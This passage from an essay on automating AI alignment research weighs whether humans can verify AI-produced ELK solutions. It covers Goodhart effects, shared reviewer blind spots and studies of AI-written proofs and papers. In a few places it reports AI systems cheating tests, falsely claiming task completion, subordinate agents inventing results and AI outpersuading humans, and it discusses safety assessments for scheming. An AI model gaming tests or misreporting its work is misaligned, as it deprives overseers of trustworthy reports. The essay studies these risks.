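The correction is fair, but it weakens what the optimists can conclude. Suppose that finding a worst-case solution would take a team 100 years and checking it would take 20. Checking would be five times faster, but still too slow for a developer who has to decide within a year. If checking is easier than finding, people can get more done with AI researchers than without them. But to rely on a particular solution, they need to be able to check it in the time they have, with few enough mistakes.

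Wentworth also said he doesn't think every important property is hard to verify. His argument requires only one property that is both hard to verify and necessary for people to survive the system. Outsourcing will readily produce research with all the properties that are easy to verify, but that research may lack the hard one. Worst-case ELK fits this pattern, since a checker can measure what a new training method costs but needs an argument to show that it makes the reporter honest. Still, Wentworth's essay ends by allowing that outsourcing most alignment work might succeed.

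In the thread about Leike's plan, Christiano took a more qualified position than the one Wentworth attributes to him. He thinks recognising good work is far easier than generating it in mathematics, physics and computer science, but that the gap is much smaller in fields that depend on complicated judgements. He put alignment somewhere in the middle, with large differences between its parts. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is likewise most hopeful about the parts that experiments or formal methods can check. Wentworth answered that evaluation is easy only where researchers already have robust formulations of the concepts involved, and that alignment lacks them. Christiano replied that people can also recognise a robust formulation more easily than they can produce one, and that "recognition is not trivial" is a different claim from "recognition is as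 hard as generation".

One formulation missing from ELK is a definition of what it means for a model to know something. An AI might propose a definition that no person would have thought of, and people might then see that it was better than their own. It is less clear whether they would see all the cases where the definition fails.

Two other commenters in the thread discussed cryptography. One thought there was basically no question that recognising a good cipher system, or a good attack on one, is easier than inventing it. The other guessed that designing AES, a widely used encryption standard, took perhaps a tenth as much effort as learning which attacks a good system must withstand. Nobody has proved that AES is secure. If ELK is similar, most of the effort of checking goes into becoming an expert, and a comparison that starts with an expert checker leaves that effort out.

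### Would the right answer be obvious?

ARC's intuition about its own problem supports the optimists. A direct translator depends on a correspondence between the predictor's model of the world and human concepts. That correspondence may be very difficult to find, but it might be obviously correct once someone sees it. Simple ciphers are similar. If each letter in a message stands for another letter, finding the key takes effort, but the right key turns the message into English and nearly any other leaves it gibberish.

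ARC didn't rest its case on the intuition that people would recognise the answer. In its builder-breaker game, that intuition doesn't count until somebody turns it into a training strategy. A strategy of showing people candidate correspondences and keeping the ones that look right would run into trouble. A human simulator gives sensible answers about diamonds and thieves that agree with everything people can see, so a wrong correspondence can also look right. People also couldn't inspect a correspondence that involved trillions of variables all at once. They would look at samples or summaries, which a bad reporter might anticipate.

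Recognising a correspondence would also be only part of checking a solution. A person might see beyond reasonable doubt that the reporter had found the diamond in one predictor and still not know whether the same method would find it in the others.

### Choosing what looks right

Wentworth's main objection to Leike was that selecting strategies that look promising to a reviewer also selects strategies that fool the reviewer. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less reliable once people optimise for it. Leike's best idea out of 1,000,000 would in practice be the one a reviewer rated highest, so the objection applies to it too.

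A commenter in the same thread tried to quantify the problem by supposing that, of all possible 10,000-bit texts (a little over a thousand characters), 2²⁰⁰ are alignment proposals that look promising to a human reviewer and 2¹⁰⁰ are correct. A promising proposal picked at random then has one chance in 2¹⁰⁰ of being correct. Selecting harder for proposals that look promising won't improve those odds, so something else has to push the system towards correct ones. More scrutiny would help. One guess in a later comment was that 2³⁰⁰ proposals might fool a reviewer during training but only 2¹⁵⁰ would fool Christiano after five years of thought. Even then, nearly all the proposals that passed his review would be wrong.

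Wentworth made a similar argument about ten-page documents. Christiano objected that it would apply equally to human authors, yet their work isn't nearly all persuasive rubbish, because people don't choose at random from everything that looks good. He suggested thinking about delegating to sociopathic humans. He thought fooling the reviewer is obviously easier than doing good work when the evaluation is short, but that doing good work rapidly becomes easier when the evaluation is long and equally well-informed critics point out holes. Wentworth replied that a human author can see how she arrived at her own proposal, whereas an AI system may reason so differently from people that faking a readable line of thought is easier for it than following one.

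Christiano thought that how well people can evaluate arguments about alignment "absolutely determines" whether delegating the work is easier than doing it themselves. The idea that evaluation might not help until people were almost perfect at it seemed obviously wrong to him. Wentworth agreed, at the end of their exchange, that this was a crux of their disagreement.

A less extreme calculation shows how both could be partly right. Suppose an AI researcher produces 1,000 proposals, of which 10 are correct, and a checker accepts 90% of the correct ones. All the figures in the table are illustrative, and the numbers of accepted proposals are averages.

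| Assumption | Correct proposals accepted | Wrong proposals accepted | Share of accepted proposals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of wrong proposals pass | 9 | 49.5 | about 15% |
| Selection for persuasiveness raises that to 30% | 9 | 297 | about 3% |
| 100 proposals are correct; 5% of wrong ones pass | 90 | 45 | about 67% |
| 100 proposals are correct; 30% of wrong ones pass | 90 | 270 | 25% |

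The first row assumes that the checker catches 19 of every 20 wrong proposals, an assumption that favours the optimists. Most of the proposals she accepts are still wrong, because there were 99 wrong proposals for every correct one to begin with. But she has raised the share of correct proposals from 1% to 15% without having to invent anything. That is useful if she can study the 58 or so accepted proposals more closely, but it doesn't justify relying on any one of them.

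Wentworth's assumption raises the pass rate for wrong proposals to 30%. The checker is no worse at recognising correct work, but more of the wrong proposals now convince her. Those who agree with Leike can answer that a capable AI researcher would also produce more correct proposals, as in the third row. Under both assumptions, shown in the last row, three quarters of what she accepts is wrong. Nobody knows the true starting share of correct proposals, but 1% is not obviously too low, since ARC's contest produced no acknowledged solution.

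Assuming that the checker accepts 90% of correct proposals also favours the optimists, but they could assume a lower rate. Suppose there are again 10 correct proposals, and a stricter checker accepts half of them but only 0.5% of the wrong ones. She accepts about five of each. Leike made the same point when he wrote that avoiding bad proposals matters much more than accepting every good one, since more computation can supply more proposals.

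A second checker also helps if her mistakes are independent of the first one's. When each passes 90% of correct proposals and 5% of wrong ones, about 77% of the proposals both accept are correct. If selection has raised the share of wrong proposals each one passes to 30%, only about 8% of those both accept are correct. If both checkers miss the same flaws, the second check adds nothing. Christiano hopes that long evaluations with informed critics will work, which depends on later checks catching what earlier ones missed. Wentworth worries that a persuasive proposal would get through because of gaps that all the checkers share.

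Leike accepted in the thread that people will eventually find it very difficult to tell good AI-written proposals from ones that only look good. He distinguished a strong claim, that people will be able to avoid accepting any bad proposal, from a weaker one, that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at generating them. He thought the strong claim was probably false, though it might hold for the first systems that can do useful alignment research, and he put most of his hope in the weaker one.

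## Why are conceptual arguments harder to check than experiments or mathematics?

Christiano thought that people recognise good mathematics or physics far more easily than they produce it, but that this advantage shrinks in fields that depend on complicated judgements. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith tries to explain the difference by dividing research according to how people evaluate it. He lists ELK in the group he thinks they evaluate worst.

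### Numbers, normal science and argument

Some research tries to improve a number. For example, a team that wants a language model to predict internet text better can measure the model's error before and after a change, so nobody has to argue about whether the change helped. Some alignment research also works this way, such as work to reduce how often a model flatters its users or cheats on tests.

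Biologists and physicists usually have to ask vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed, what its results mean and what to try next. Carlsmith still thinks people have a fairly good record of judging this "normal science", since experts agree about a lot and have made clear progress. He attributes this record to scientists continually testing their ideas against new data and being able to use formal methods, meaning the kind of checking that mathematicians do. Fields that lack enough of either seem weaker to him. Neuroscientists have limited access to the brain, economists often can't run controlled experiments, and physicists struggle to settle disputes about theories that make no testable predictions.

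Carlsmith calls research "conceptual" when neither experiments nor formal methods help much. People think about a question, argue, and come to a view, but they don't then get to see the answer. His examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debates. People do eventually learn whether a forecast was right, but too late to help anyone who had to act on it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a major conceptual breakthrough, but it isn't conceptual research in this sense, because people could check its mathematics and test its predictions.

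Carlsmith rates the human record on conceptual research as "pretty weak" because people in these fields disagree so widely, for so long, and with so little prospect of settling it. He accepts that thinking about a question gives some signal, and that philosophy has made progress. Philosophers also agree more about which work is excellent than about which work is right. Recognising quality may be enough for Carlsmith's goal, which is to get AI systems to do research as good as the best people's. But a developer who relies on a worst-case solution needs it to be correct, however good the work is in other respects. Alignment researchers don't even agree about which existing work in their field is good.

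### Is this just a scale from easy to hard?

One commenter on Carlsmith's essay called his three groups an unnecessary distraction and thought he should have discussed a spectrum from easy to hard to verify. In normal science, the commenter argued, a few people with good judgement work out the answer early from hints and indirect evidence, then gather more evidence because they can't convince everybody else. For example, a geologist whose colleague rejects seven lines of evidence for plate tectonics can sail to the mid-Atlantic ridge and look for more. The commenter thought philosophers have no comparable way to get more evidence, so bad ideas survive in philosophy, and bad philosophers keep their careers and hire others like themselves.

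Carlsmith agreed that ease of verification is what ultimately matters, but he wanted to explain where it comes from. He thinks experiments and formal methods are two of the main sources. For ELK, a scale seems more useful than three groups, because different parts of one solution belong at different points on it. The geology story also suggests that when people have to decide about an AI system's proposal, one or two experts may see that it is wrong but have no way to convince the others.

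A second commenter pointed out that normal science is full of conceptual work. The commenter had looked up how long nerve cells take to reabsorb the molecules they use as signals, and found one figure of about 1 millisecond and another of about 10. Each experiment would give the same result if repeated. According to the commenter, the figures differ because one experiment, thought to measure reabsorption, actually measured how fast the molecules clear the gap between cells, which happens sooner. Carlsmith replied that coming up with this explanation takes conceptual thinking, but that people could plausibly test it once an AI system had suggested it.

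The commenter disagreed, and gave an example that applies directly to ELK. If an AI system says a paper is missing a key idea and names it, you can usually check whether it is right, but if it says the paper looks good, you can't check that nothing is missing. Carlsmith thought other fields had the same difficulty, since an AI system asked for a more efficient network design might also fail to mention its best idea. That seems right about missed opportunities, but the second-best network design still works, whereas a worst-case solution fails if it has even one counterexample that nobody noticed.

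### Where the parts of an ELK solution fall

The table lists four things that an AI researcher might hand to a checker, roughly from easiest to hardest to verify.

| Part of the research | How to check it | What is left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem about a stated model | Follow the proof | Whether real AI systems resemble the model |
| A counterexample | Fill in the details of one case and look for a contradiction | Whether the case is possible |
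| A definition, such as of "knowing" | Try it on examples | Whether it gives the right answer in cases nobody has tried |
| A claim that a strategy covers every case | Try to find a counterexample | Whether somebody better at looking would have found one |

A mathematician can check whether Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem follows from its assumptions without having an opinion about AI. Carlsmith notes that people have historically done decently at questions like "is this math correct?" without a computer to check each step. But checking the proof doesn't establish whether a trained network resembles the agents in the theorem.

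*My research methodology* (2021), which Christiano wrote before the ELK report, describes how he checks a counterexample. He was considering imitative generalisation, which searches for a model of the world that people can understand and that also predicts the data well. He imagined it failing because the AI system had learned to simulate the world atom by atom, and could read its predictions off the simulation without connecting atoms to the things people care about. When he filled in the details, he found that this was impossible, because the computer is part of the world and would have to run a detailed simulation of itself. But he could repair the story. The system might reason more roughly about some parts of the world and still use concepts that are lower-level than human ones, or just alien, and then the original problem returns.

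In the comments, Rohin Shah asked how Christiano decides that such a story is convincing enough to give up on a method. Christiano answered that he treats a story as plausible until someone proves it implausible, which he called a pretty low bar. A low bar is reasonable because wrongly rejecting a counterexample is more dangerous than wrongly accepting one.

Definitions are harder to check because a wrong one may contain no contradiction. Christiano compares alignment to the early days of modern cryptography, when researchers told stories about how somebody might learn something about a secret, and only gradually turned them into precise definitions. One such definition is semantic security, which requires, roughly, that an encrypted message give an eavesdropper no useful information about its contents. He admits that alignment's problem statement is still "incredibly imprecise", and that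 most of theoretical computer science gets through this stage quickly. But very few people have worked on alignment in his way, so he doesn't think it has clearly taken unusually long. The comparison gives some reason to hope that ELK will get precise definitions, but it is less help to someone who has to decide whether a definition produced by an AI system is the right one.

The last row of the table is the hardest, and a worst-case solution needs it. Christiano expects, at best, "some convincing arguments and some years of trying-and-failing" to find a plausible way for the method to go wrong. He doesn't expect a literal proof of safety. He told another commenter that after failing for a while, one can start to ask why such failures of the method seem impossible, and try to write an argument that they are. This argument would be better than a list of failed attempts because other people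 could check its steps. But its premises would have to be true of every system that training might produce, and somebody would have to judge whether they were.

Shah's question was partly about a long-standing objection to iterated amplification, a proposal to train AI systems by breaking hard questions into parts that people can handle. Shah recalled that several people, probably including Christiano, had objected early on that it would have trouble with tasks like translating between two languages when the people involved know only one of them. He thought Christiano's later reason for pessimism was mostly a clearer and more general version of this objection. Christiano remembered discussing the translation example at a workshop in about 2016, but in mid-2017 he still thought that something like iterated amplification might work without too many big changes. He said that someone could probably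 always have described a way it might fail. This is one person's recollection of one proposal, and Christiano spent some of the intervening years on applied work, but it suggests that an expert can hear the right objection and take a long time to see how much it matters.

### How much do simple cases help?

Christiano answers the objection that this work is too much like philosophy by pointing to simple test cases, such as the Bayes nets he and his colleagues use. These are easier to reason about than real systems, and a worst-case method has to work on them too. In *My research methodology*, he says that worst-case alignment feels to him like a problem in mathematics or theoretical computer science, where it is surprisingly often possible either to solve a problem or to understand clearly why nobody can.

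Conceptual research can also be fast, since nobody has to wait for experiments, and Carlsmith mentions this as a reason it might be easier to automate than experimental research. He also found the AI systems of early 2025 decent at philosophy, better than most smart undergraduates, and useful for thinking through conceptual questions. But he worries more about evaluating conceptual alignment research than any other kind, and he would automate experimental work first.

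Simple cases help much more with rejecting a strategy than with accepting one. Christiano doubts that a method that fails on simple reasoning would work on complex reasoning, but he finds it more plausible that a method might work on simple reasoning but fail on complex reasoning. In that case, he plans to start with simple reasoning and then move on to complex reasoning, where the checker no longer has the advantage of easy examples.

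### Errors that nobody notices

Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, use a slightly different division, taken from Leike, between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a paper's results imply, has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree.

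Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. Anybody can tell whether a picture has a bus in it, even though it is difficult to state exactly what makes it a picture of a bus. Bowkis and colleagues worry about "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", where human judgement is systematically flawed. They give the example of the luminiferous aether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists thought light waves must travel through. Physicists widely accepted it without supporting evidence, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced them to give it up.

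Physics recovered because physicists could keep testing. Bowkis and colleagues don't think alignment researchers can rely on continued testing, because a mistaken assessment might lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. Charlie Griffin makes the same point in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026): people can't deploy a misaligned superintelligence, watch the catastrophe and then adjust the weights. Even that experiment would test a worst-case ELK method on only one system.

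Human researchers make undetected errors too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect that AI systems' errors will be harder to find.

- Training rewards AI systems for research that people approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be ones that reviewers miss.
- AI systems may make mistakes that no person would make. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming under the file name "scheming_test.py", and so give the test away to the model that is taking it. A reviewer may not think to look for this.
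- Copies of one AI system share their weights, training data and training methods, so they may all make the same mistake.
- AI systems can write so much that reviewers have to hurry, and it becomes harder to see which results depend on each other.
- A solution for very capable systems may rest on concepts or arguments that people can't follow at all.

The arguments for most of these reasons are theoretical and leave open how often reviewers miss errors in AI-written research. The first reason, which resembles Wentworth's objection to Leike, seems the most serious for ELK, because developers who train an AI system to propose strategies have little evidence of whether the strategies work except reviewers' opinions. The second may also matter, because people who judge ELK proposals have learned what to look for from human proposals, and an AI system might make different mistakes.

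### From safety assessments to a theoretical solution

Bowkis and colleagues discuss what they call an overall safety assessment, rather than ELK in particular. This assessment is an estimate of how likely it is that the next AI system is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal). People would build the estimate from many pieces of indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and would have to judge how much they can infer from each one about the new system.

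A worst-case solution would avoid part of this difficulty. If an argument covers every system that training might produce, nobody has to guess whether the next system resembles the last one. A theoretical argument also does no harm while critics review it, so they can keep looking for flaws for as long as the developer is willing to wait, though that may not be long under the bootstrapping plan.

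Bowkis and colleagues' discussion of combining evidence needs more adaptation. They imagine ten papers by an AI system, each of which gives some evidence that its successor isn't scheming. The risk looks low if the ten are independent, but it may be much higher if they all assume the same theory of how AI systems behave, even though each paper is correct given its stated uncertainty. Selecting a few key papers would simplify the problem, but if an AI system selects them, people have to trust its judgement about which papers matter.

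A theoretical solution need not come with experiments. The main evidence that it has no counterexample would be that many reviewers had looked for one and failed. But reviewers who share assumptions can all miss the same counterexample, and they may share assumptions because they all learned the subject from ARC's report or are copies of the same AI system.

The following figures are invented for illustration. Suppose that a wrong proposal has one flaw, and that each reviewer misses it 30% of the time. If reviewers' mistakes are independent, the chance that all n of them miss it is

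0.3ⁿ.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the flaw lies in a blind spot that all the reviewers share, in which case none of them sees it. Otherwise they make independent mistakes, and each misses the flaw two times in nine, which keeps each reviewer's overall rate at 30%. The chance that all of them miss it is then

0.1 + 0.9 × (2/9)ⁿ.

| Number of reviewers | All miss the flaw, if mistakes are independent | All miss the flaw, with a 10% chance of a shared blind spot |
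|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 14.4% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 10.05% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 10.00% |

With ten reviewers, the shared blind spot makes a flaw about 17,000 times more likely to get past all of them. After the fifth reviewer, adding more with the same blind spot hardly helps. Testing the reviewers one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem, because each misses 30% of flaws whether or not they share the blind spot.

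The difference greatly affects how much a reader should trust an approved proposal. Suppose that 1% of proposals are correct and that reviewers always approve correct ones. If all ten reviewers approve a proposal, the chance that it is correct is more than 99.9% if their mistakes are independent, but only about 9% if they have the shared blind spot. The 10% rate of approving incorrect proposals may also be too low for an AI researcher trained on these reviewers' approval, since that training would favour flaws that none of them can see.

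Adding one reviewer who thinks differently would help more. An eleventh reviewer who also misses 30% of flaws, but whose mistakes are independent of the others', would reduce the chance that everyone misses the flaw from 10% to 3%. Such a reviewer may be hard to identify, because people can't list the blind spots they share.

Correlation has the opposite effect on a chain of reasoning, in which every step has to be right. If an argument has ten steps, each 95% likely to be correct, and the errors are independent, the whole argument is about 60% likely to be correct. If the steps are either all right or all wrong, it is 95% likely to be correct. So a solution that can be written as a deductive argument is less exposed to this problem than a safety assessment is. But one of its steps would have to be that it covers every case. If the only support for that step is that nobody has found another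 case, reviewers with a shared blind spot could all accept it and be wrong.

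## How well do people catch errors in research written by AI systems?

The 30% miss rate in that example is an assumption. To measure the real rate, experimenters would need AI-written research, ideally about ELK, with errors that they knew about and the reviewers didn't. Studies of AI-written mathematics, machine-learning papers and political persuasion each meet some of these conditions, but none used ELK theory, and most were designed to measure the AI systems rather than the people checking them.

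### Expert referees and AI-written proofs

Reviewers have a good chance of catching errors in mathematics, because experts usually end up agreeing about whether a proof works. In the First Proof project (2026), mathematicians give AI systems research problems whose solutions they have found but not published. In its third test, in October 2026, five systems had 24 hours to attempt ten problems without human help. Thirty experts then graded the answers. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) describes the review as double blind, with separate marks for correctness, exposition and attribution of earlier work.

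Correctness marks ran from -1 to 1, and an answer passed if its average was at least 0.5, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). ProofCouncil, an academic system that combines models from several companies, passed nine problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed seven by itself, and the other three systems passed four, three and none. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that a proof can pass with minor, easily corrected errors.

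The organisers introduced negative marks to encourage systems to give no answer rather than a wrong one. Siege, a system from Anthropic, gave no answer to five of the ten problems, but two of the five answers it did give still failed. GPT-6 Astra answered all ten, and three failed. So a system's decision to submit a proof is still weak evidence that the proof is right.

In *First Proof Second Batch* (June 2026), Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues collected 39 proofs from four AI systems and had two or three specialists referee each one. The referees repeatedly complained that the systems handled routine steps in meticulous detail but glossed over the hardest ones. Some proofs asserted that a key claim followed from "standard arguments", and some cited papers that didn't contain the claimed result.

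For example, one problem asked when a weighted sum of random zeros and ones is likely enough to reach its own average. One answer relied on a comparison theorem presented as a consequence of published work. The theorem doesn't seem to appear in the works cited, and the reviews give an explicit counterexample. All three referees recommended rejection. Finding a counterexample is the breaker's move in ARC's game, and it worked here because the claim was precise enough to have one.

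Another answer was an attempted proof that a certain kind of mathematical structure doesn't exist, when the contributors had already found one. Anyone who knew their result could reject that answer without reading the argument, but a person checking an ELK solution has no known result to compare it with.

The referees could also recognise good work they hadn't expected. One system impressed them by solving a problem about random processes with a different method from the contributors'. This supports Leike's view that people can judge ideas they didn't produce. However, Abouzaid and colleagues found that the systems tended to do best when a problem resembled one in the literature. Three systems solved a problem about Möbius bands by adapting the contributor's published proof of a related theorem, and no such proof exists for worst-case ELK.

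The organisers also told referees to class an error as minor rather than major only if they were confident enough in a specialist's ability to fix it that the correction would not need review. The error in ARC's penalty on slow reporters would count as major under this rule, because each repair needed a new search for counterexamples.

None of these results gives a miss rate, because they don't include errors that every referee missed. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) turned 16 of the second-batch proofs into a test for automatic checkers. It lists 24 errors in 13 of them and treats the other three as correct. The answer key comes from the referees' reports, so the test can measure how many of their findings a program reproduces, but not how many errors the referees missed.

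### Errors that got past the first check

Missed errors are found when someone checks the same work again. OpenAI published attempts at First Proof's first ten problems in February 2026, and its *First Proof submissions* records how it changed its mind about one of them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, describe OpenAI's much larger release that October, which covered 372 open problems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports what OSVerify, an AI checker built by the same researchers, found in papers that had already passed other reviews.

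| AI-written or AI-assisted work | Earlier check | What came out later | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt at First Proof's second problem | OpenAI thought it likely correct | Outside analysis persuaded OpenAI that it was wrong | OpenAI |
| Eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems | OpenAI's internal review | A nontrivial mistake in each, though the main conclusions survived revision | *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* |
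| Proof of the Manin constant conjecture, early draft | Twelve rounds of AI checks found no error | One error, which affected three places | *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* |
| OpenAI's October release | OpenAI released it as solutions | Within four days, 3 proofs withdrawn and 14 in need of repair | Leech and colleagues |

These are known failures, so they can't show how often a first check succeeds. The 17 affected proofs in the October release are less than 5% of the 372 problems, but people had had only four days to look for errors. Leech and colleagues add that repairs are normal in research mathematics. They also report that OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 problems, so the published proofs had already been selected in some way.

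The twelve checks of the Manin proof look like an example of the shared blind spot described earlier. If each check had an independent 50% chance of missing the error, all twelve would miss it about once in 4,000 tries. Either each check was very likely to miss this error, or the checkers, which ran on models from just two companies, shared a weakness. But OSVerify's developers chose which cases to report, and a few striking cases are little evidence of how often this happens. AI systems did all twelve checks, so the case also provides no evidence about whether human referees would have missed the error.

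The record is more favourable for the ten mathematical results that OpenAI announced on 1 August 2026. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reviews 18 assessments of them and reports no surviving, confirmed, substantive error in a principal result. Sienicki and Sienicki didn't reconstruct all the proofs themselves, and "surviving" excludes any error that somebody has since repaired.

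Later work proved a stronger theorem for one of the ten. That is better evidence than another favourable review, because a reviewer can repeat a mistake that a separate proof would avoid. But some of the later work had substantial AI help, so it may be less independent than it looks.

*Gödel Test* (Feldman and Karbasi, 2025), an older study, describes how a wrong proof looks to a reader. Feldman and Karbasi tested GPT-5 on five conjectures about submodular maximisation, a branch of optimisation that deals with diminishing returns. They thought a strong student could solve all five within a day. For each one, they gave GPT-5 one or two relevant papers but withheld their own conjecture, then went through its answer in detail.

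GPT-5 produced nearly correct proofs for the three easier problems, and in one case it refuted Feldman and Karbasi's conjecture by deriving a different result. Its proofs for the other two problems were wrong, but they looked plausible and even convincing until detailed examination revealed deep flaws. In the harder of the two, GPT-5 chose the algorithm Feldman and Karbasi had in mind, and readers may be slower to question an argument that starts with an approach they would have used themselves. Feldman and Karbasi now doubt that their idea is enough.

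Even a nearly correct proof took careful reading. One answer cited a "standard mask bound" that neither researcher had heard of, though the result it gave was true, and used an inequality without checking the condition under which it holds. Feldman and Karbasi tested only five conjectures and one model because checking takes so much labour. When they say they were nearly convinced, that is also just the impression of two experts, who didn't record how long they took or compare themselves with other readers. GPT-5 is now an old model, and First Proof's results suggest that its successors are right far more often, though that doesn't show that their remaining errors are easier to see.

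AI systems also don't reliably say when they have failed. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) analysed more than 1,700 incorrect solutions from models of mid-2025. Only 114 of them included an admission that the model couldn't solve the problem, and one model, o3, wrote all but five of those admissions.

### When researchers judged an AI agent's answer to their own question

Open-ended research usually has no published answer to check against, so Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used reviewers who had already worked on the question. They took two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public. They gave an AI agent the central question of each paper, then asked the original researchers to review the agent's paper.

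One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the data reaching a certain kind of model has changed in character. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, and extra computing power for experiments. The reviewers gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections, and rated their confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5.

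The agents had done all the engineering without help. The reviewers objected to lapses in the agents' judgement, such as hand-picking data and drawing conclusions that went beyond the evidence. In the second project, several signals from inside the model failed to detect the change, and the agent concluded that no such signal would work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap, a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

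Someone defending an ELK strategy could easily make the same mistake of claiming that there is no counterexample because they failed to find one. Nguyen had spent months on the question, so he knew how much the agent had left untried. A person checking a new ELK strategy may not have that knowledge.

AI reviewers raised many of the same objections while the agents were still working, but they mixed serious problems with minor ones. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of rethinking the research. David Africa, who reviewed the persona paper, found it "dense and heavily hedged", often so much that it obscured what the agent had done. Criticism can therefore lead to more caveats without fixing the underlying flaw, which leaves a human checker with more to read before finding it.

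Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence that the agents hid or misrepresented experiments to tell a better story. In five cases, a subordinate agent invented or misreported results, and the agent in charge caught the problem before the final draft. The agents also dropped some attractive claims when experiments contradicted them. In the persona project, for example, a comparison with a rival method overturned the paper's main result.

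The study shows that well-prepared experts can confidently reject poor AI-written research. It can't show how often they would accept a convincing but wrong paper, because neither paper was convincing. The reviewers also knew an AI system had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, which could have affected the design or interpretation. A second run of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had mostly the same failures. If newer systems write better papers, reviewers will have a harder job.

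### How far do reviewers agree about human research?

Reviewers also disagree about papers written by people. In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS organisers tested this by having two separate committees review the same papers. According to a summary by Kirgis and colleagues, about half of the variation in scores was subjective, and the committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the organisers had repeated the review.

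Disagreeing about a quarter of papers is a lot when most papers are rejected. Suppose each committee accepts 24 papers out of 100 and they disagree about 24. Each has then accepted 12 papers that the other rejected, which is half its list. If each had picked 24 papers at random, they would have disagreed about 36 on average. So under these assumptions the committees do better than chance, but not by a wide margin.

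These experiments measured agreement about whether to publish a paper, a decision that depends on the paper's interest and originality as well as its correctness. NeurIPS tells reviewers to examine the core arguments but not to verify every line. Two committees could also agree to accept a paper because both had missed the same error. The figures therefore don't measure how often reviewers miss errors in human research, so they can't be compared with a rate for AI research.

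The findings on reviewer inconsistency are more relevant to the earlier stage, when someone chooses a few of an AI system's many proposals for closer study. That choice resembles a conference's decision about which papers to accept. If reviewers are this inconsistent, a correct but unfamiliar strategy could easily be rejected before anyone checks it properly.

### Overstated success and persuasion

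An AI system asked for a worst-case solution may be facing an impossible task. Developers have tested models on impossible coding tasks and published the results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. Bowkis and colleagues cite two system cards from 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples. These figures measure different behaviour, so they don't show which model is more honest.

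Bowkis and colleagues think many errors of this kind are still fairly easy to catch. With code, a person can often run the program or look at how it passed the test. Neither check would show whether a worst-case solution to ELK works. The experimenters also knew beforehand that the coding tasks were impossible, whereas nobody knows whether worst-case ELK can be solved.

A checker who discusses a proposal with the system that wrote it faces another difficulty, because current systems are very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters,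 even though the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours each researching them. In another experiment, AI raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers.

Much of the advantage seems to come from the amount of information AI systems supply. They wrote an average of 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited AI to messages of human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. AI's lead over human persuaders was only modestly smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points).

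Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test research review. Their participants gave opinions on policy, for which the experiment had no correct answers, and talked for a median of 14 minutes. An ELK specialist with weeks to study a written argument is in a very different position. Still, the results are a reason for her to form a view of the argument before talking to its author, and perhaps to limit how much the author can write back. These experiments didn't test whether either precaution would help her find a flaw.

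### Is conceptual argument the hardest to check?

Carlsmith expects people to evaluate conceptual research less well than experiments or mathematics. The studies of AI-written research fit a weaker claim, that experts can find errors in mathematics when they have precise statements to check. They don't establish how well people evaluate the three kinds of research relative to each other, because they used different reviewers, AI systems and amounts of time. None of them had people rate philosophical or alignment arguments, so they don't measure how much experts would agree about those.

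The clearest examples of missed errors come from mathematics, so counting known misses would give the opposite order. But mathematicians discover these misses because a later reader can point to the false step. If reviewers accept a mistaken conceptual argument, the error may never be recorded.

Even First Proof does not test the more conceptual part of mathematics. Abouzaid and colleagues say that finding the right definitions and frameworks is at least as important as proving theorems, but that they have no concrete proposal for testing whether AI systems can do it. Their referees checked proofs for problems that had already been stated, so the referees' success is little evidence of how well people would judge a new definition of what a model knows.

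Bowkis and colleagues suggest an experiment that would measure missed errors more directly. One team prompts an AI agent to hide errors in a set of research papers, and another team tries to find them with AI help. A version for ELK could use strategies that ARC has already refuted. An AI system would write the strongest defence it could of each strategy, and capable researchers who hadn't seen ARC's counterexamples would decide whether to accept the strategy. The experimenters could then count how often the researchers accepted a flawed strategy. They couldn't measure how often people reject a correct solution, because nobody has one.

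## Can a formal proof settle whether a solution works?

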